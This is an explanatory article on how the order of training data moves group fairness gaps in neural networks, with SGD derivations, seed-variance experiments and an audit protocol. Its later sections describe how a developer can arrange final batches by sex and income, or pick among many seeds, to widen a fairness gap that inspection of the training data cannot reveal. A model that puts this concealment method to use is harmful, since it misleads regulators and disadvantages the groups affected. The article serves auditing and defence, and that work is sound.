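# Random data order in machine learning: whether it makes models fair, how attackers exploit a non-random order, and how to audit it

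## What random data order is and what it promises

A neural network learns from its training set a few records at a time. Data order is the sequence in which the network receives those records, including which ones it receives together. Most developers shuffle the records first, mainly because this speeds up training. Shuffling also sounds impartial, so people can easily conclude that a model trained in random order is neutral.

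In April 2021 Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the universities of Cambridge and Edinburgh, described on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper how someone could abuse the order of training data. Suppose a company or a country wants a secretly sexist credit-scoring system but also wants to pretend that the training was fair. It assembles financial data that represent the whole population, so an inspector would find no false records or missing groups. It then starts the training on ten rich men and ten poor women from that set, and what Anderson called "initialisation bias" makes the model sexist.

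The example is a thought experiment. The post announced a paper that Anderson co-wrote, *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021), which used images and news text and left fairness to future work. Later experiments suggest that records near the end of training matter more than records at the start. Anderson's general point still holds despite that correction, and a little mathematics shows why.

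### Batches, epochs and shuffles

A network is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it, its weights, which the equations below write as $\theta$. A loss function measures how far the network's output for a record is from the right answer. The gradient of the loss lists its slope with respect to every weight, so a small move against the gradient lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over the whole training set before every move would cost too much. Developers instead compute it on a small set of records, a batch, move the weights a little and go on to the next batch:

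$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L_k(\theta_k)$$

Here $L_k$ is the average loss over batch $k$, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and one pass through the whole training set is called an epoch. In the main income-prediction experiments of *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023), a batch holds 128 records, an epoch takes 1,070 batches, and training runs for 300 epochs. That makes 321,000 updates, each starting from the weights the previous update produced.

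Textbooks and practitioners mean different things by "stochastic" gradient descent. In the textbook version, each step draws at random from the whole training set, so one record may come up twice in an epoch and another not at all. Liu (2026) notes in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent* that actual training code goes through the set in a permuted order and uses each record once per epoch. Mishchenko, Khaled and Richtárik (2020), in *Random Reshuffling*, distinguish three ways of getting the permutation. Random reshuffling, the usual practice in deep learning, draws a new one for every epoch. Shuffle-once draws a single random permutation and repeats it. The incremental gradient method repeats a non-random permutation, which may be the order in which the data came in or one picked by an adversary. Someone who saw only one epoch could not tell from the procedure which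 method was in use.

The randomness normally comes from a pseudorandom number generator (PRNG), a deterministic algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a random-looking sequence. The same seed and software produce exactly the same shuffle. In the set-up of Ganesh and colleagues, the seed and the epoch number together determine the order of each epoch. Epochs 57 and 58 of a run therefore have different orders, but epoch 57 has the same order in any two runs that share a seed. This makes results easier to reproduce, but it also means that the order of all 321,000 batches depends on one number, supplied by a person or a default setting, and on a generator that may have weaknesses of its own.

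### What sampling at random gives

The mathematical case for random sampling fits on one line. Divide the training set into $N$ batches of equal size, so that the loss $L$ over the whole set is the mean of the batch losses. Pick one batch, giving each the same chance $1/N$. The expected gradient is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla L_i(\theta)] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L_i(\theta) = \nabla L(\theta)$$

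On average, a random batch moves the weights exactly as the whole training set would. Statisticians therefore call the batch's update an unbiased estimate. The term can mislead in a discussion of fairness, because it describes the average of the estimate, not how the model treats men and women.

The equation also holds only on average. As Shumailov and colleagues stress, a given batch can lie very far from the mean, and Anderson's opening batch is a good example. If a population were equal parts rich men, poor men, rich women and poor women, a random batch of twenty would contain only rich men and poor women about once in a million draws. In that batch, sex predicts wealth perfectly. The equation allows such a batch and guarantees only that other batches balance it out, provided the batches really are drawn at random.

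Even this guarantee weakens under random reshuffling. Mishchenko and colleagues note that after the first step of an epoch, the expected gradient, given the current weights, no longer equals the full gradient, because the records already used have shaped the weights and cannot come up again until the next epoch. Liu proves that random reshuffling nevertheless has a convergence guarantee at least as good as that of textbook SGD at any reasonable step size and after any number of epochs, and a strictly better one in some regimes. The proof covers smooth convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, but the losses of neural networks are not convex. It bounds the gap between the average loss that training reaches and the lowest possible average loss, without distinguishing between groups of people.

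### One epoch to second order

Why does the order matter at all, if every record gets its turn? Because each gradient depends on where the earlier steps have left the weights. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, work this out for one epoch. Let $\theta_1$ be the weights at the start. By the time batch $j$ comes up, the earlier batches have moved them by roughly $-\eta\sum_{k<j}\nabla L_k(\theta_1)$. That shift changes the gradient of batch $j$ by the shift times the Hessian $\nabla^2 L_j$, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Adding up all $N$ steps gives

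$$\theta_{N+1} = \theta_1 - \eta\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j}\nabla^2 L_j(\theta_1)\,\nabla L_k(\theta_1) + O(N^3\eta^3)$$

The term in $\eta$ is a plain sum, so it is the same in any order. To first order in $\eta$, an epoch of SGD is therefore one large step along the full gradient. The term in $\eta^2$ pairs each batch only with those that came before it, so its value depends on the order. Shumailov and colleagues identify this as the term an attacker can exploit.

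With just two batches, or two data sets, the comparison becomes very compact. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, gives the difference between training on A then B and training on B then A:

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} = \eta^2\,(H_B\,g_A - H_A\,g_B) + O(\eta^3)$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ the Hessian of each loss at the starting point. The expression in brackets is known to mathematicians as a Lie bracket. Where it vanishes everywhere, as *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning* (2023) explains, following the gradient of one loss and then the other leads to the same place as the reverse.

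The formula describes real training very well for single small steps. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, compared the formula with the measured difference in several small networks and found a ratio between 0.99 and 1.00 for learning rates up to 0.01. Sweeney used the bracket to predict which of two orders would give a language model the lower loss on a target data set. For instruction tuning, the prediction was right in 98.1% of cases after one step on each data set and in 73.1% after twenty. So order effects do occur in large models, but the formula becomes less accurate as steps accumulate. Smith and colleagues' expansion assumes that $N\eta$ is small, which they call an extreme approximation. The expansion proves that order affects the result, but it can't be used to predict how large the effect will be over 321,000 updates.

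Smith and colleagues also averaged the $\eta^2$ term over every possible sequence of the same batches. The average amounts to training on a slightly modified loss, with a small added penalty on the size of the batch gradients. But they emphasise that this describes the mean over shuffles and not the path of any individual run, and someone judging a finished model has only one run to go on.

### Two groups and one weight

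A model with a single weight, $\theta$, illustrates all of this. Let group A's loss be $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and group B's be $\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$. Group A's loss is lowest at $\theta = 1$, group B's at $\theta = -1$, and the average of the two at $\theta = 0$, where each group has a loss of 0.5. Training starts there, with a learning rate of 0.5 and one batch per group.

Take A first. Its gradient at 0 is $-1$, so the weight moves to 0.5. At 0.5 the gradient of B is 1.5, and the weight moves back by 0.75, to $-0.25$. In the order B then A the same arithmetic ends at $+0.25$. The data are the same and so is the number of steps, and training began at the fairest point available. Yet after A then B, group A has a loss of 0.78 and group B a loss of 0.28. The bracket formula gives the difference between the two endpoints exactly: both Hessians are 1, so it is $0.25 \times (-1 - 1) = -0.5$.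 (The halfway point also shows the bias that Mishchenko and colleagues describe. At 0.5 the full gradient is 0.5, but only B is left to draw, and its gradient is 1.5.)

Now repeat the order A then B for ever. One epoch turns $\theta$ into $(1-\eta)^2\theta - \eta^2$, and the value that this leaves unchanged is

$$\theta = -\frac{\eta}{2-\eta}$$

which is $-1/3$ at a learning rate of 0.5. With B then A the weight settles at $+1/3$. The group seen last comes out ahead, with a loss of 0.22 against 0.89. In fact the two orders trace the same cycle. The weight swings to $+1/3$ after every step on A and to $-1/3$ after every step on B, and only the moment at which training stops decides who benefits. The survey *Incremental Gradient, Subgradient, and Proximal Methods for Convex Optimization* (2015) gives the general rule: at a constant step size, methods of this kind typically oscillate around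 the solution, by an amount roughly proportional to the step. A smaller learning rate therefore shrinks the effect. At 0.1 the weight settles about 0.053 from the centre, and at 0.01 about 0.005.

Suppose instead that a fair coin picks the order anew for each epoch, which is a small version of random reshuffling. Averaged over many runs, the weight is 0 and neither group is favoured. But at a learning rate of 0.5, each epoch divides the current weight by four and then adds or subtracts 0.25, so every run finishes at least $1/6$ away from 0. Each finished model favours whichever group the last toss put second, and the other group's loss is between about two and four times as high. At a learning rate of 0.01, the imbalance is much smaller, because many old tosses count almost as much as the latest one and largely cancel out. The typical distance from 0 falls to about 0.0005, a tenth of the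 distance under the fixed order.

The toy model exaggerates the effect of order, because real batches mix the groups and real networks have far more than one weight with which to fit them. But later data also outweigh earlier data in small networks when the data come in large blocks. Kwapong trained networks on one image task and then on another, for several hundred steps each, and found that they ended near the optimum for the second task but got worse at the first. In one run, accuracy on the first task fell from 99% to about 16%. Shuffling is partly meant to prevent such blocks. Anderson's twenty records come at the start of the run, and in the toy model their influence would halve with every later step. For his scheme to work, a network's early steps would have to commit it to a path that later data could not undo. The toy model cannot test whether this happens because it is convex.

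### What counts as equal treatment

Losses are used to train a credit model, but people judge the model by its decisions. Ganesh and colleagues use three of the several measures for comparing decisions across groups. An example of an invented lender with 200 applicants can illustrate them.

| | Would repay | Approved among these | Would default | Approved among these | Approved in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
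| 100 men | 60 | 48 | 40 | 8 | 56 |
| 100 women | 40 | 28 | 60 | 9 | 37 |

Demographic parity compares the share of each group that gets the favourable decision. The lender approves 56% of men and 37% of women, a gap of 19 percentage points.

Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who deserve approval, which here means those who would repay. This rate, called the true positive rate, is 80% for men (48 of 60) and 70% for women (28 of 40), so the gap is 10 percentage points.

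Average odds also accounts for mistaken approvals. The false positive rate, the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves, is 20% for men and 15% for women. Average odds is the mean of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates, here $(10 + 5)/2 = 7.5$ points. The ideal value for all three measures is zero.

The same model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. If the lender approved women at the men's rates, 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, it would approve 44 of them. The gaps in equal opportunity and average odds would both fall to zero, but demographic parity would still show a gap of 12 points, because fewer women would repay in this example. A claim that a data order made a model fair therefore means little unless it specifies the measure.

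### Three claims that a shuffle seems to support

People who say "we trained on randomly ordered data" may mean that nobody chose the order, that a random order produces equal outcomes across groups, or that it protects the training run against tampering. Each of these claims could be true while the others are false, and the unbiased-gradient result doesn't prove any of them.

The equation can't show that nobody chose the order, because it assumes that every batch is equally likely to come up. Shumailov and colleagues observe that people rarely test or enforce this randomness in practice. The finished order can't show on its own whether the shuffle was fair, because a fair shuffle is exactly as likely to produce a particular order sorted by sex as any other particular order. Even when every shuffle is random, a developer can choose the order by training fifty models with fifty seeds and releasing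 the one whose gap between groups suits her.

Even a perfect shuffle also doesn't guarantee equal outcomes across groups. The gradient of a random batch matches the full gradient on average, but the full gradient reflects any imbalance in the training set. If group A makes up 90% of the data in the toy example, the average loss is lowest at $\theta = 0.8$, where group A has a loss of 0.02 and group B a loss of 1.62. Unbiased gradients lead to that point. Results also vary between runs. As the coin-toss version shows, the gap between groups can average zero over many shuffles even if every single model has a gap.

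The equation assumes that the sampler works as intended, so it no longer applies if an attacker controls the sampler. Shumailov and colleagues list places where an attacker could interfere, including the operating system, the disk and the sampling software. Even a properly random shuffle protects only the order of the data. If someone has added false records to the training set, random reshuffling will still present each one to the network once per epoch. On Light Blue Touchpaper, Anderson drew a comparison with cryptography, where designers learned repeatedly that "if you rely on random numbers, they had better actually be random", and that no adversary should get near the pipeline that generates them.

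## Measuring how much the order alone moves the gap between groups

In the toy model, a fair coin decided the order of each epoch, and every finished model still favoured one group. Researchers test whether real networks behave like this by training the same network on the same data many times, changing only the shuffle between runs, and comparing the final gaps between groups.

Earlier experiments had changed the shuffle together with other things. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) reports on pretrained language models that researchers fine-tuned, or trained further, to detect toxic text. Across seeds, the balanced accuracy of one model, DeBERTa-L, stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, while the gap between groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. A single training run could have produced one of the best combinations of accuracy and fairness or one of the worst. But the seed determined both the batches and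 the initial weights of the last layers, so the experiment could not show which had moved the gap.

### Separating the order from the initial weights

Ganesh and colleagues used separate random seeds for the initial weights and the data order. They trained 50 networks varying both seeds, 50 varying only the initial weights and 50 varying only the order. Each network was small, with one hidden layer of 64 units. The main data set, ACSIncome, holds survey records of 195,665 Californians from 2018, and the networks predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. The researchers compared women with men and used the same training and test data throughout.

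At epoch 300, average odds varied about as widely when only the data order changed as when both the order and the initial weights changed. The spread was much smaller when only the initial weights changed. Overall performance varied far less than average odds, which still varied widely when the researchers added established methods for reducing bias.

They also followed each run from epoch 100 to epoch 300. Accuracy had settled by then, but average odds kept jumping from one epoch to the next, and never settled even in a run that they extended to 3,000 epochs. Average odds jumped together in runs with the same order and different initial weights, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.04 between runs with the same initial weights and different orders.

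A simple model helps in reading these numbers. Suppose that the score in each epoch is the sum of a part set by the order and an unrelated part peculiar to the run. The correlation between two runs with the same order is then

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{order}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{order}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

so 0.94 would mean that the order accounts for 94% of the variance from epoch to epoch. The correlation gives no information about the size of the jumps, however, because two runs that wobble in step by a hundredth of a point would score just as high. It also ignores any constant difference between runs. The comparison at epoch 300 fills both gaps: the spread across orders was wide, and different initial weights did not push the runs far apart.

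The pattern held under several changes to the training and on two other data sets, ACSEmployment and CelebA. The task in ACSEmployment is to predict whether a person has a job, and the task in CelebA is to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph is smiling.

| Setting | Correlation with the same order, different initial weights | Correlation with the same initial weights, different orders |
|---|---|---|
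| ACSIncome, default settings | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| ACSEmployment | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| CelebA | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| ACSIncome, batches of 16 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| ACSIncome, hidden layers of 2,048 and 64 units | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| ACSIncome, 10% dropout | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| ACSIncome, 30% dropout | 0.80 | 0.13 |

Dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's connections at every training step, weakened the influence of the order and narrowed the overall range of average odds. The rise from 0.04 to 0.13 in the last column may be because the researchers used the epoch number as the seed for dropout, so runs with different orders shared the same dropout pattern in each epoch.

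The CelebA experiment trained only a small network, using features that a large pretrained network had already extracted from the photographs. All of these results therefore describe small networks.

### Why the smallest group swings most

To find the cause, Ganesh and colleagues counted the people whose prediction changed at least once after epoch 100. In ACSIncome, women earning more than $50,000 are the smallest of the four combinations of sex and income, and the share of them whose prediction changed was almost twice that of any other combination. These changes barely affect overall accuracy, because the group is small and many of the changes cancel out. But the true positive rate for women depends on this group alone, so average odds changes when that rate does.

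The researchers then measured how uncertain the trained network was about each person. They ran it 1,000 times, switching off random connections each time, and recorded how much the output varied. They did the same with a Bayesian network, which holds a range of values for each weight instead of a single number. With both methods, groups that were smaller in the training data had a larger share of members with very uncertain predictions. A slight shift in the weights, such as one caused by a new shuffle, is enough to flip an uncertain prediction.

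Small numbers are not the only source of this uncertainty. Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, trained sets of networks with identical designs on image collections in which every class had the same number of examples. The networks still disagreed much more on the ten classes with the lowest accuracy than on the ten with the highest. On a task about hair colour in CelebA, where blond men are rare, combining the predictions of 20 networks raised accuracy for this group from 9.44% to 21.80%, while the overall figure rose only from 92.02% to 94.04%. Combining networks helps only where they make different mistakes, so a good part of the group's error depended on the run. (Initial weights and random alterations to the images varied here too, along with the order.)

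A small group in the test data can produce a similar pattern by chance. In *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) trained models on the notes of intensive-care patients, using 1,000 pairs of seeds for shuffling and initial weights. Models with similar overall performance differed widely in their results for minority patients. But the test set for predicting deaths in hospital contained only 49 Asian patients, so a single changed prediction moved that group's accuracy by two percentage points. When they cut every group down to the size of the smallest, the results for the majority groups varied about as much as those for the minority groups. In most tasks, a seed's apparent fairness on the validation data also gave little or no indication of its fairness on the test data, which suggests that much of the apparent difference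 between seeds was noise. The problem is less serious for ACSIncome, whose test set has about 39,000 people.

### Larger and fine-tuned networks

In the closest recent test of the result in a larger model, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model with 2 billion parameters, using six seeds. Every run started from the same weights, so the seed could affect only the data order and dropout. They defined the gap as the difference between the highest and lowest word error rates of any ethnic group, divided by the overall rate.

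For comparison, the researchers also varied how strongly the model compresses its audio input, a design choice they expected to affect fairness. In a grid of three seeds and three levels of compression, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the ethnicity gap and compression for 8.3%. But compression accounted for about 90% of the variation in the gender and age gaps. A developer who finds that one gap is stable across seeds therefore can't assume that the others are.

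Ordinary validation would have missed the problem. On held-out recordings similar to the training data, the error rates of the six runs differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection outside the training data, they differed by 8.57 points, and the seed with the lowest error rate on the held-out recordings had the highest. Three seeds of an 8-billion-parameter version differed by 0.06 points on the held-out recordings and 2.66 on Common Voice. These figures compare overall error rates, not gaps between groups.

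When Ginjala and colleagues switched dropout off for four of the seeds, 78% of the standard deviation in the ethnicity gap remained, which is about 61% of the variance. The data order is therefore the most likely main cause. They do not claim it is the only cause, because they had not forced the graphics processors to do their arithmetic in the same sequence each time.

This precaution matters because training runs can differ even when the seed, data order and initial weights are the same. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021), Qian, Pham and colleagues trained image classifiers 16 times with all three fixed. In the most extreme case, the gap in demographic parity ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Parallel software and rounding caused the differences. In another case, two identical runs scored 17.9% and 20.4%, on either side of the 20% threshold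 that a US legal case had used for the same measure. For one model without bias mitigation, however, the gap in demographic parity varied by less than 0.1 points.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) suggests why rounding errors can have as much effect as a new shuffle. With full-length training, varying only the initial weights, only the data order or only the random alterations to the images produced as much variance in accuracy as varying all three at once, over 4,000 runs per condition. In short runs, slightly changing a single initial weight led to different predictions for 7.0 to 7.5% of the test examples. Almost any disturbance to such a network leads to a different model, and the variance can't be meaningfully divided among the sources because each one alone can produce all of it.

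That study measured accuracy, not group gaps, but it limits what one can conclude from the 0.94. In the small networks of Ganesh and colleagues, changing the order was enough to change the gap, and fixing the order was enough to hold it nearly constant. The evidence from larger networks supports the claim that a new order can change the gap, but gives little reason to expect that a fixed order would keep it constant.

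Some results depend little on the seed. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with three seeds each and tested them for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". The biases varied modestly with the seed and much more with the pretrained model. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026), a measure of how fine-tuning shifts a Llama model's internal representations of social groups had a standard deviation of only 0.003 across three seeds. Neither experiment measured differences in error rates between groups of people or varied the order of the pretraining data. The pretraining seed can matter too. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of the language model BERT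 from scratch with different seeds and, according to Ganesh and colleagues, found significant variance in fairness.

The clearest case of stability involves a much simpler model, logistic regression. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) ran a bias-mitigation procedure based on it with 20 seeds. The results by gender and by residency were identical every time. For age, the procedure changed 86 predictions in 19 of the runs and 87 in the other. Logistic regression has a convex loss, and a suitable solver can get so close to the minimum that the path it took hardly affects the result.

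More training data may reduce the seed's effect, but not reliably. When Ginjala and colleagues increased the training speech from 460 to 960 hours and made it more varied, the number of comparisons in which the seed mattered more than compression fell from 23 of 30 to 6 of 30. But between 100 and 460 hours, the spread across seeds grew by a factor of 1.37. A developer would need to measure the spread at the scale of the model she intends to release.

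### How to run the test

The usual way of repeating a fairness experiment does not isolate the effect of data order. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) lists random seeds, sampling, training settings and the train-test split as causes of differences between runs. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) applied each bias-mitigation method 20 times to each task, with a new split each time. This is reasonable for judging a method in general, but it can't show how much of the variation came from the shuffle.

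To isolate the effect of order, an auditor should use the same data split and saved initial weights in every run. The shuffle needs its own seed, and dropout and other random components should be off or have separate, fixed seeds. She then trains the network many times, changing only the shuffle seed and using the same settings and number of epochs as for the real model.

Two controls make the result easier to interpret. Repeating an identical run several times, with the same order seed, shows how much variation comes from software. If the gap between groups varies as much across these runs as across runs with different orders, the auditor can't attribute the variation to the order. Repeating some of the orders with different initial weights shows whether the result depends on those weights.

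The number of runs depends on what she wants to establish. For roughly normal scores, the relative error of a variance estimated from $n$ runs is $\sqrt{2/(n-1)}$, and taking the square root halves it, so for the standard deviation $s$

$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}(s)}{\sigma} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(n-1)}}$$

She may also want to know how often a shuffle would push the gap above some limit. If none of the $n$ runs exceeds the limit, she can be 95% confident that the share of all shuffles that would exceed it is at most $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$.

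| Runs | Relative error of the standard deviation | Standard error of the mean gap, in standard deviations | Share of shuffles that could still exceed the limit if no run did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.58 | 63% |
| 5 | 35% | 0.45 | 45% |
| 10 | 24% | 0.32 | 26% |
| 20 | 16% | 0.22 | 14% |
| 50 | 10% | 0.14 | 6% |

If two of five runs differ widely, the gap is unstable, but five similar runs aren't enough to show that it is stable. Twenty runs is a sensible number for a small model, and fifty is better if a regulator will rely on the gap staying below a limit. For a large model, the budget may allow only five or six.

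If a gap has standard deviation $\sigma$ across seeds, the difference between two independent runs has standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, so it exceeds ordinary variation between seeds only if it is larger than about $1.96\sqrt2\,\sigma = 2.77\,\sigma$. For the ethnicity gap in the speech model, $\sigma$ was 0.108 and the threshold 0.30. Ginjala and colleagues warn that such figures, based on six runs, are accurate only to an order of magnitude. In an example from Qian and colleagues, a debiasing method appeared to reduce a measure of bias when single runs were compared, with 6.1% against 7.8% without the method. Averaged over 16 runs, the method made the bias worse, at 8.7% against 7.4%. Only 34.4% of the 32 papers on fairness in deep learning that they surveyed used more than one run.

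The auditor's report should include every score as well as the mean and standard deviation. A range on its own is hard to compare across studies because it grows with the number of runs. For normally distributed scores, it averages about 2.5 standard deviations with six runs and 4.5 with fifty. The report should also include each group's error rates and the sign of the gap. Average odds, as Ganesh and colleagues calculate it, uses absolute differences, so it doesn't show whether a model always favours men or favours men on some shuffles and women on others.

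Uncertainty from the test data belongs in a separate column. Many researchers calculate it by bootstrapping, which means resampling the test records and recomputing the score. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate in the speech experiment, the 95% bootstrap interval for one run was 1.76 points wide, while the six seeds spanned 4.68 points. A larger test set narrows only the bootstrap interval. When the researchers expanded their test set for accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the interval for the ratio between the highest and lowest error rates became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds barely changed, from 1.273 to 1.219. (This ratio closely followed overall accuracy, which is a good reason to report accuracy as well.)

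Finally, the report should identify the run that produced the released model, since the developer may have picked the one that looked best. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) warns that randomness can become a scapegoat for a model's harm, drawing attention away from the people responsible. A developer who measured the spread before releasing a single run can't simply blame chance, because she knew the risk.

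### Using the epochs of one run instead

Fifty runs take fifty times as much compute as one, so Ganesh and colleagues propose estimating the spread across runs from a single run. They measure the group gap after every epoch, once accuracy has settled, and use the spread across epochs as the estimate. This method assumes that the latest epoch largely determines the gap, so that each new shuffle within a run acts much like a new seed. When they took 1,000 saved models from different runs and epochs and trained each for one more epoch, all in the same random order, the models' average odds went from widely scattered to close to a common value.

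To test the substitute, they compared average odds at epoch 300 across 200 runs with average odds from epochs 100 to 300 of one run. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical distance between two cumulative distribution curves, was 0.07, with a p-value of 0.712. This p-value is the probability of seeing a distance of at least 0.07 if both sets of scores came from the same distribution, but the paper describes it as the probability that they did. With about 200 scores on each side, the test would flag only distances above roughly 0.14 at the usual 5% level, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The test also assumes independent scores, but each epoch of a run starts from the previous epoch's final weights.

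The substitute could mislead an auditor in several situations. Many developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which shrinks the swings, so earlier epochs would overstate the variation between finished models. If the gap is still drifting, as it was in the experiments with batches of 1,024, the spread across epochs partly measures the drift. The spread could also understate the differences between runs if early batches or initial weights commit a network to one of several lasting solutions, because all its epochs would then lie near that solution.

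The method also doesn't work for models that see their data only once. The main runs of Ginjala and colleagues lasted a single epoch, so there were no successive epochs to compare. When models train for several epochs, an auditor can check the method with a few complete runs. If the final gaps of those runs differ more than the gaps across the late epochs of any one run, the auditor should not use the method.

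## How choosing the order can favour one group

In the experiments described so far, the shuffles were not chosen for their results. A developer who wants a particular result can arrange the records herself, or shuffle them randomly many times and keep the order she likes best. Neither method alters the data, so an inspector who looked only at the training set would find nothing wrong.

### Steering a trained network with its last batches

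Ganesh and colleagues first tested orders that had come up by chance. They trained a separate model, found the epochs with the best and worst average odds on validation data, and took a sequence of batches from the end of each. They then took 1,000 saved models from 50 runs, as in their test with a shared random epoch, and trained them all a little further on the same sequence.

The longer the shared sequence, the closer the models' average odds came to each other. Batches from the best epoch pulled all the models towards low average odds, and batches from the worst epoch pulled them towards high. Ganesh and colleagues charted this for up to 200 batches, which is less than a fifth of an epoch and about 0.06% of the updates in a full run. The average-odds scale on their charts runs from about 6% to 10%, roughly the range seen across ordinary runs. Much of the difference in average odds between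 runs therefore comes from a few hundred recent batches.

As a check, the researchers also picked the shared batches at random rather than from the end of the epoch. The models still converged, but on arbitrary scores, neither the best nor the worst. This makes sense because the score at the end of an epoch mostly reflects the batches just before it.

The paper offers two possible explanations for why models with such different histories respond alike. Separately trained networks may sit in low-loss regions with no barrier of high loss between them, or they may all have learned essentially the same function with the weights arranged differently. The experiments do not test either explanation.

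### Arranging the records by sex and income

The next step was to build an order by hand. The developer chooses the mix of groups and labels for the final batches. She fills batches in exactly that mix until one combination of group and label runs out, then shuffles the leftover records and puts them at the front of the epoch, so every record still appears once.

For example, a training set of 900 people might contain 450 men, 150 women who earn more than $50,000 and 300 women who earn less. In the final batches, the balanced order includes one low-earning woman for every high-earning woman, and the adversarial order includes three. Both orders keep the ratio of women to men and the proportion of high earners among the men the same throughout.

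| | High-earning women | Low-earning women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole training set | 150 | 300 | 450 |
| Balanced order, first 300 records | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Balanced order, last 600 records | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Adversarial order, first 100 records | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Adversarial order, last 800 records | 100 | 300 | 400 |

Both orders contain the same 900 people, but the adversarial order puts a third of the high-earning women early.

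Ganesh and colleagues took 50 fully trained models and trained each for one more epoch in an order of this kind. They varied the ratio for women from about 1:10 to about 10:1, then did the same for men. Accuracy for each combination of sex and income followed the ratio in the final batches. Overall accuracy dropped noticeably at the extreme ratios but changed little in between, even where the accuracy of individual groups changed a lot. A developer could therefore change the gap between groups substantially with little effect on overall accuracy, the figure usually reported.

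They then tested the 1:1 and 1:3 orders on models trained in three ways. The first was plain training. The second was reweighing, which gives more weight to records from under-represented combinations of group and label. The third added an equalized-odds loss, which penalizes differences in the model's error rates between groups.

With plain training, one epoch of the balanced order lowered average odds to a level competitive with established methods for reducing bias. One epoch of the adversarial order made average odds significantly worse, while overall performance held up. The paper shows these results in bar charts, with average odds on a scale from 0% to 20% and overall performance (the F1 score, which combines missed high earners and false alarms) on a scale from 60% to 80%. The adversarial effect is therefore probably well under 20 percentage points, but the charts do not support a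 more exact figure. Ganesh and colleagues report the same pattern for ACSEmployment and CelebA.

With reweighing, the balanced order unexpectedly increased the bias, which this time ran against men. To see why, suppose that 270 of the 450 men in the invented training set are high earners. Standard reweighing gives each record a weight equal to the number of records with the same sex and income level that one would expect if sex and income were unrelated, divided by the actual number. There are 420 high earners in total, so one would expect 210 of them to be women. There are only 150, so each gets a weight of 1.4. Low-earning women get 0.8, high-earning men 0.78 and low-earning men 1.33.

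| Ratio of high to low earners, after weighting | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Whole training set | 7:8 | 7:8 |
| Final batches of the balanced order | 7:4 | 7:8 |
| Final batches of the adversarial order | 7:12 | 7:8 |

Over the whole dataset, the weights balance women and men. The balanced order has already corrected the imbalance, so adding the weights makes high-earning women count too much. In the adversarial order, the same weights are too weak to make up for the missing high-earning women. This agrees with Ganesh and colleagues' finding that reweighing did not protect the models.

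The equalized-odds loss did better because it depends on the model's current errors instead of fixed counts. As the adversarial order made the model more biased, the penalty grew. This limited the bias, but the gap still widened.

A regulator who learns that a developer used a recognised method for reducing bias therefore can't conclude that the order did no harm. However, the result comes only from small models. In a summary of the work, Ganesh and colleagues point out that each update in their setting changes the model a lot, and that very large models usually train with lower learning rates or bigger batches. They tried batches of 1,024 and a tenth of the learning rate, but those models had not converged, and they advise against comparing the results. In the toy model, a smaller learning rate reduced the advantage of the group seen last. A developer who lowers the learning rate towards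 zero at the end of training would probably weaken this manipulation too, even without meaning to.

### The balanced order as a remedy

The balanced order is practical for honest use because it needs only one extra epoch of training, no new data and no change to the loss function. A developer could apply it to a finished model in a small fraction of the original training time.

*FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020), a better-known method, works on a similar principle. It nests ordinary SGD inside an outer problem that adjusts what goes into the batches. During training, FairBatch checks the model's accuracy for each group, and if accuracy is higher for one group, it raises the other group's share of the next batches (*Responsible AI Challenges in End-to-end Machine Learning*, 2021). It can aim at demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds. Roh and colleagues report that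 it matches or beats the best existing methods on accuracy, fairness and running time. A developer can install it by replacing the single line of code that selects the batches.

FairBatch repeats some records and leaves others out, which changes how much of each group the model sees overall, whereas the balanced order shows every record once and changes only when the model sees it. Ganesh and colleagues argue that their result explains why FairBatch works. They also argue that its constant readjustment may be unnecessary, because a developer can set the mix of groups she wants in the final batches and the model will adapt immediately. That is plausible for the small networks they tested, but they compared the balanced order with reweighing and the equalized-odds loss, not with FairBatch.

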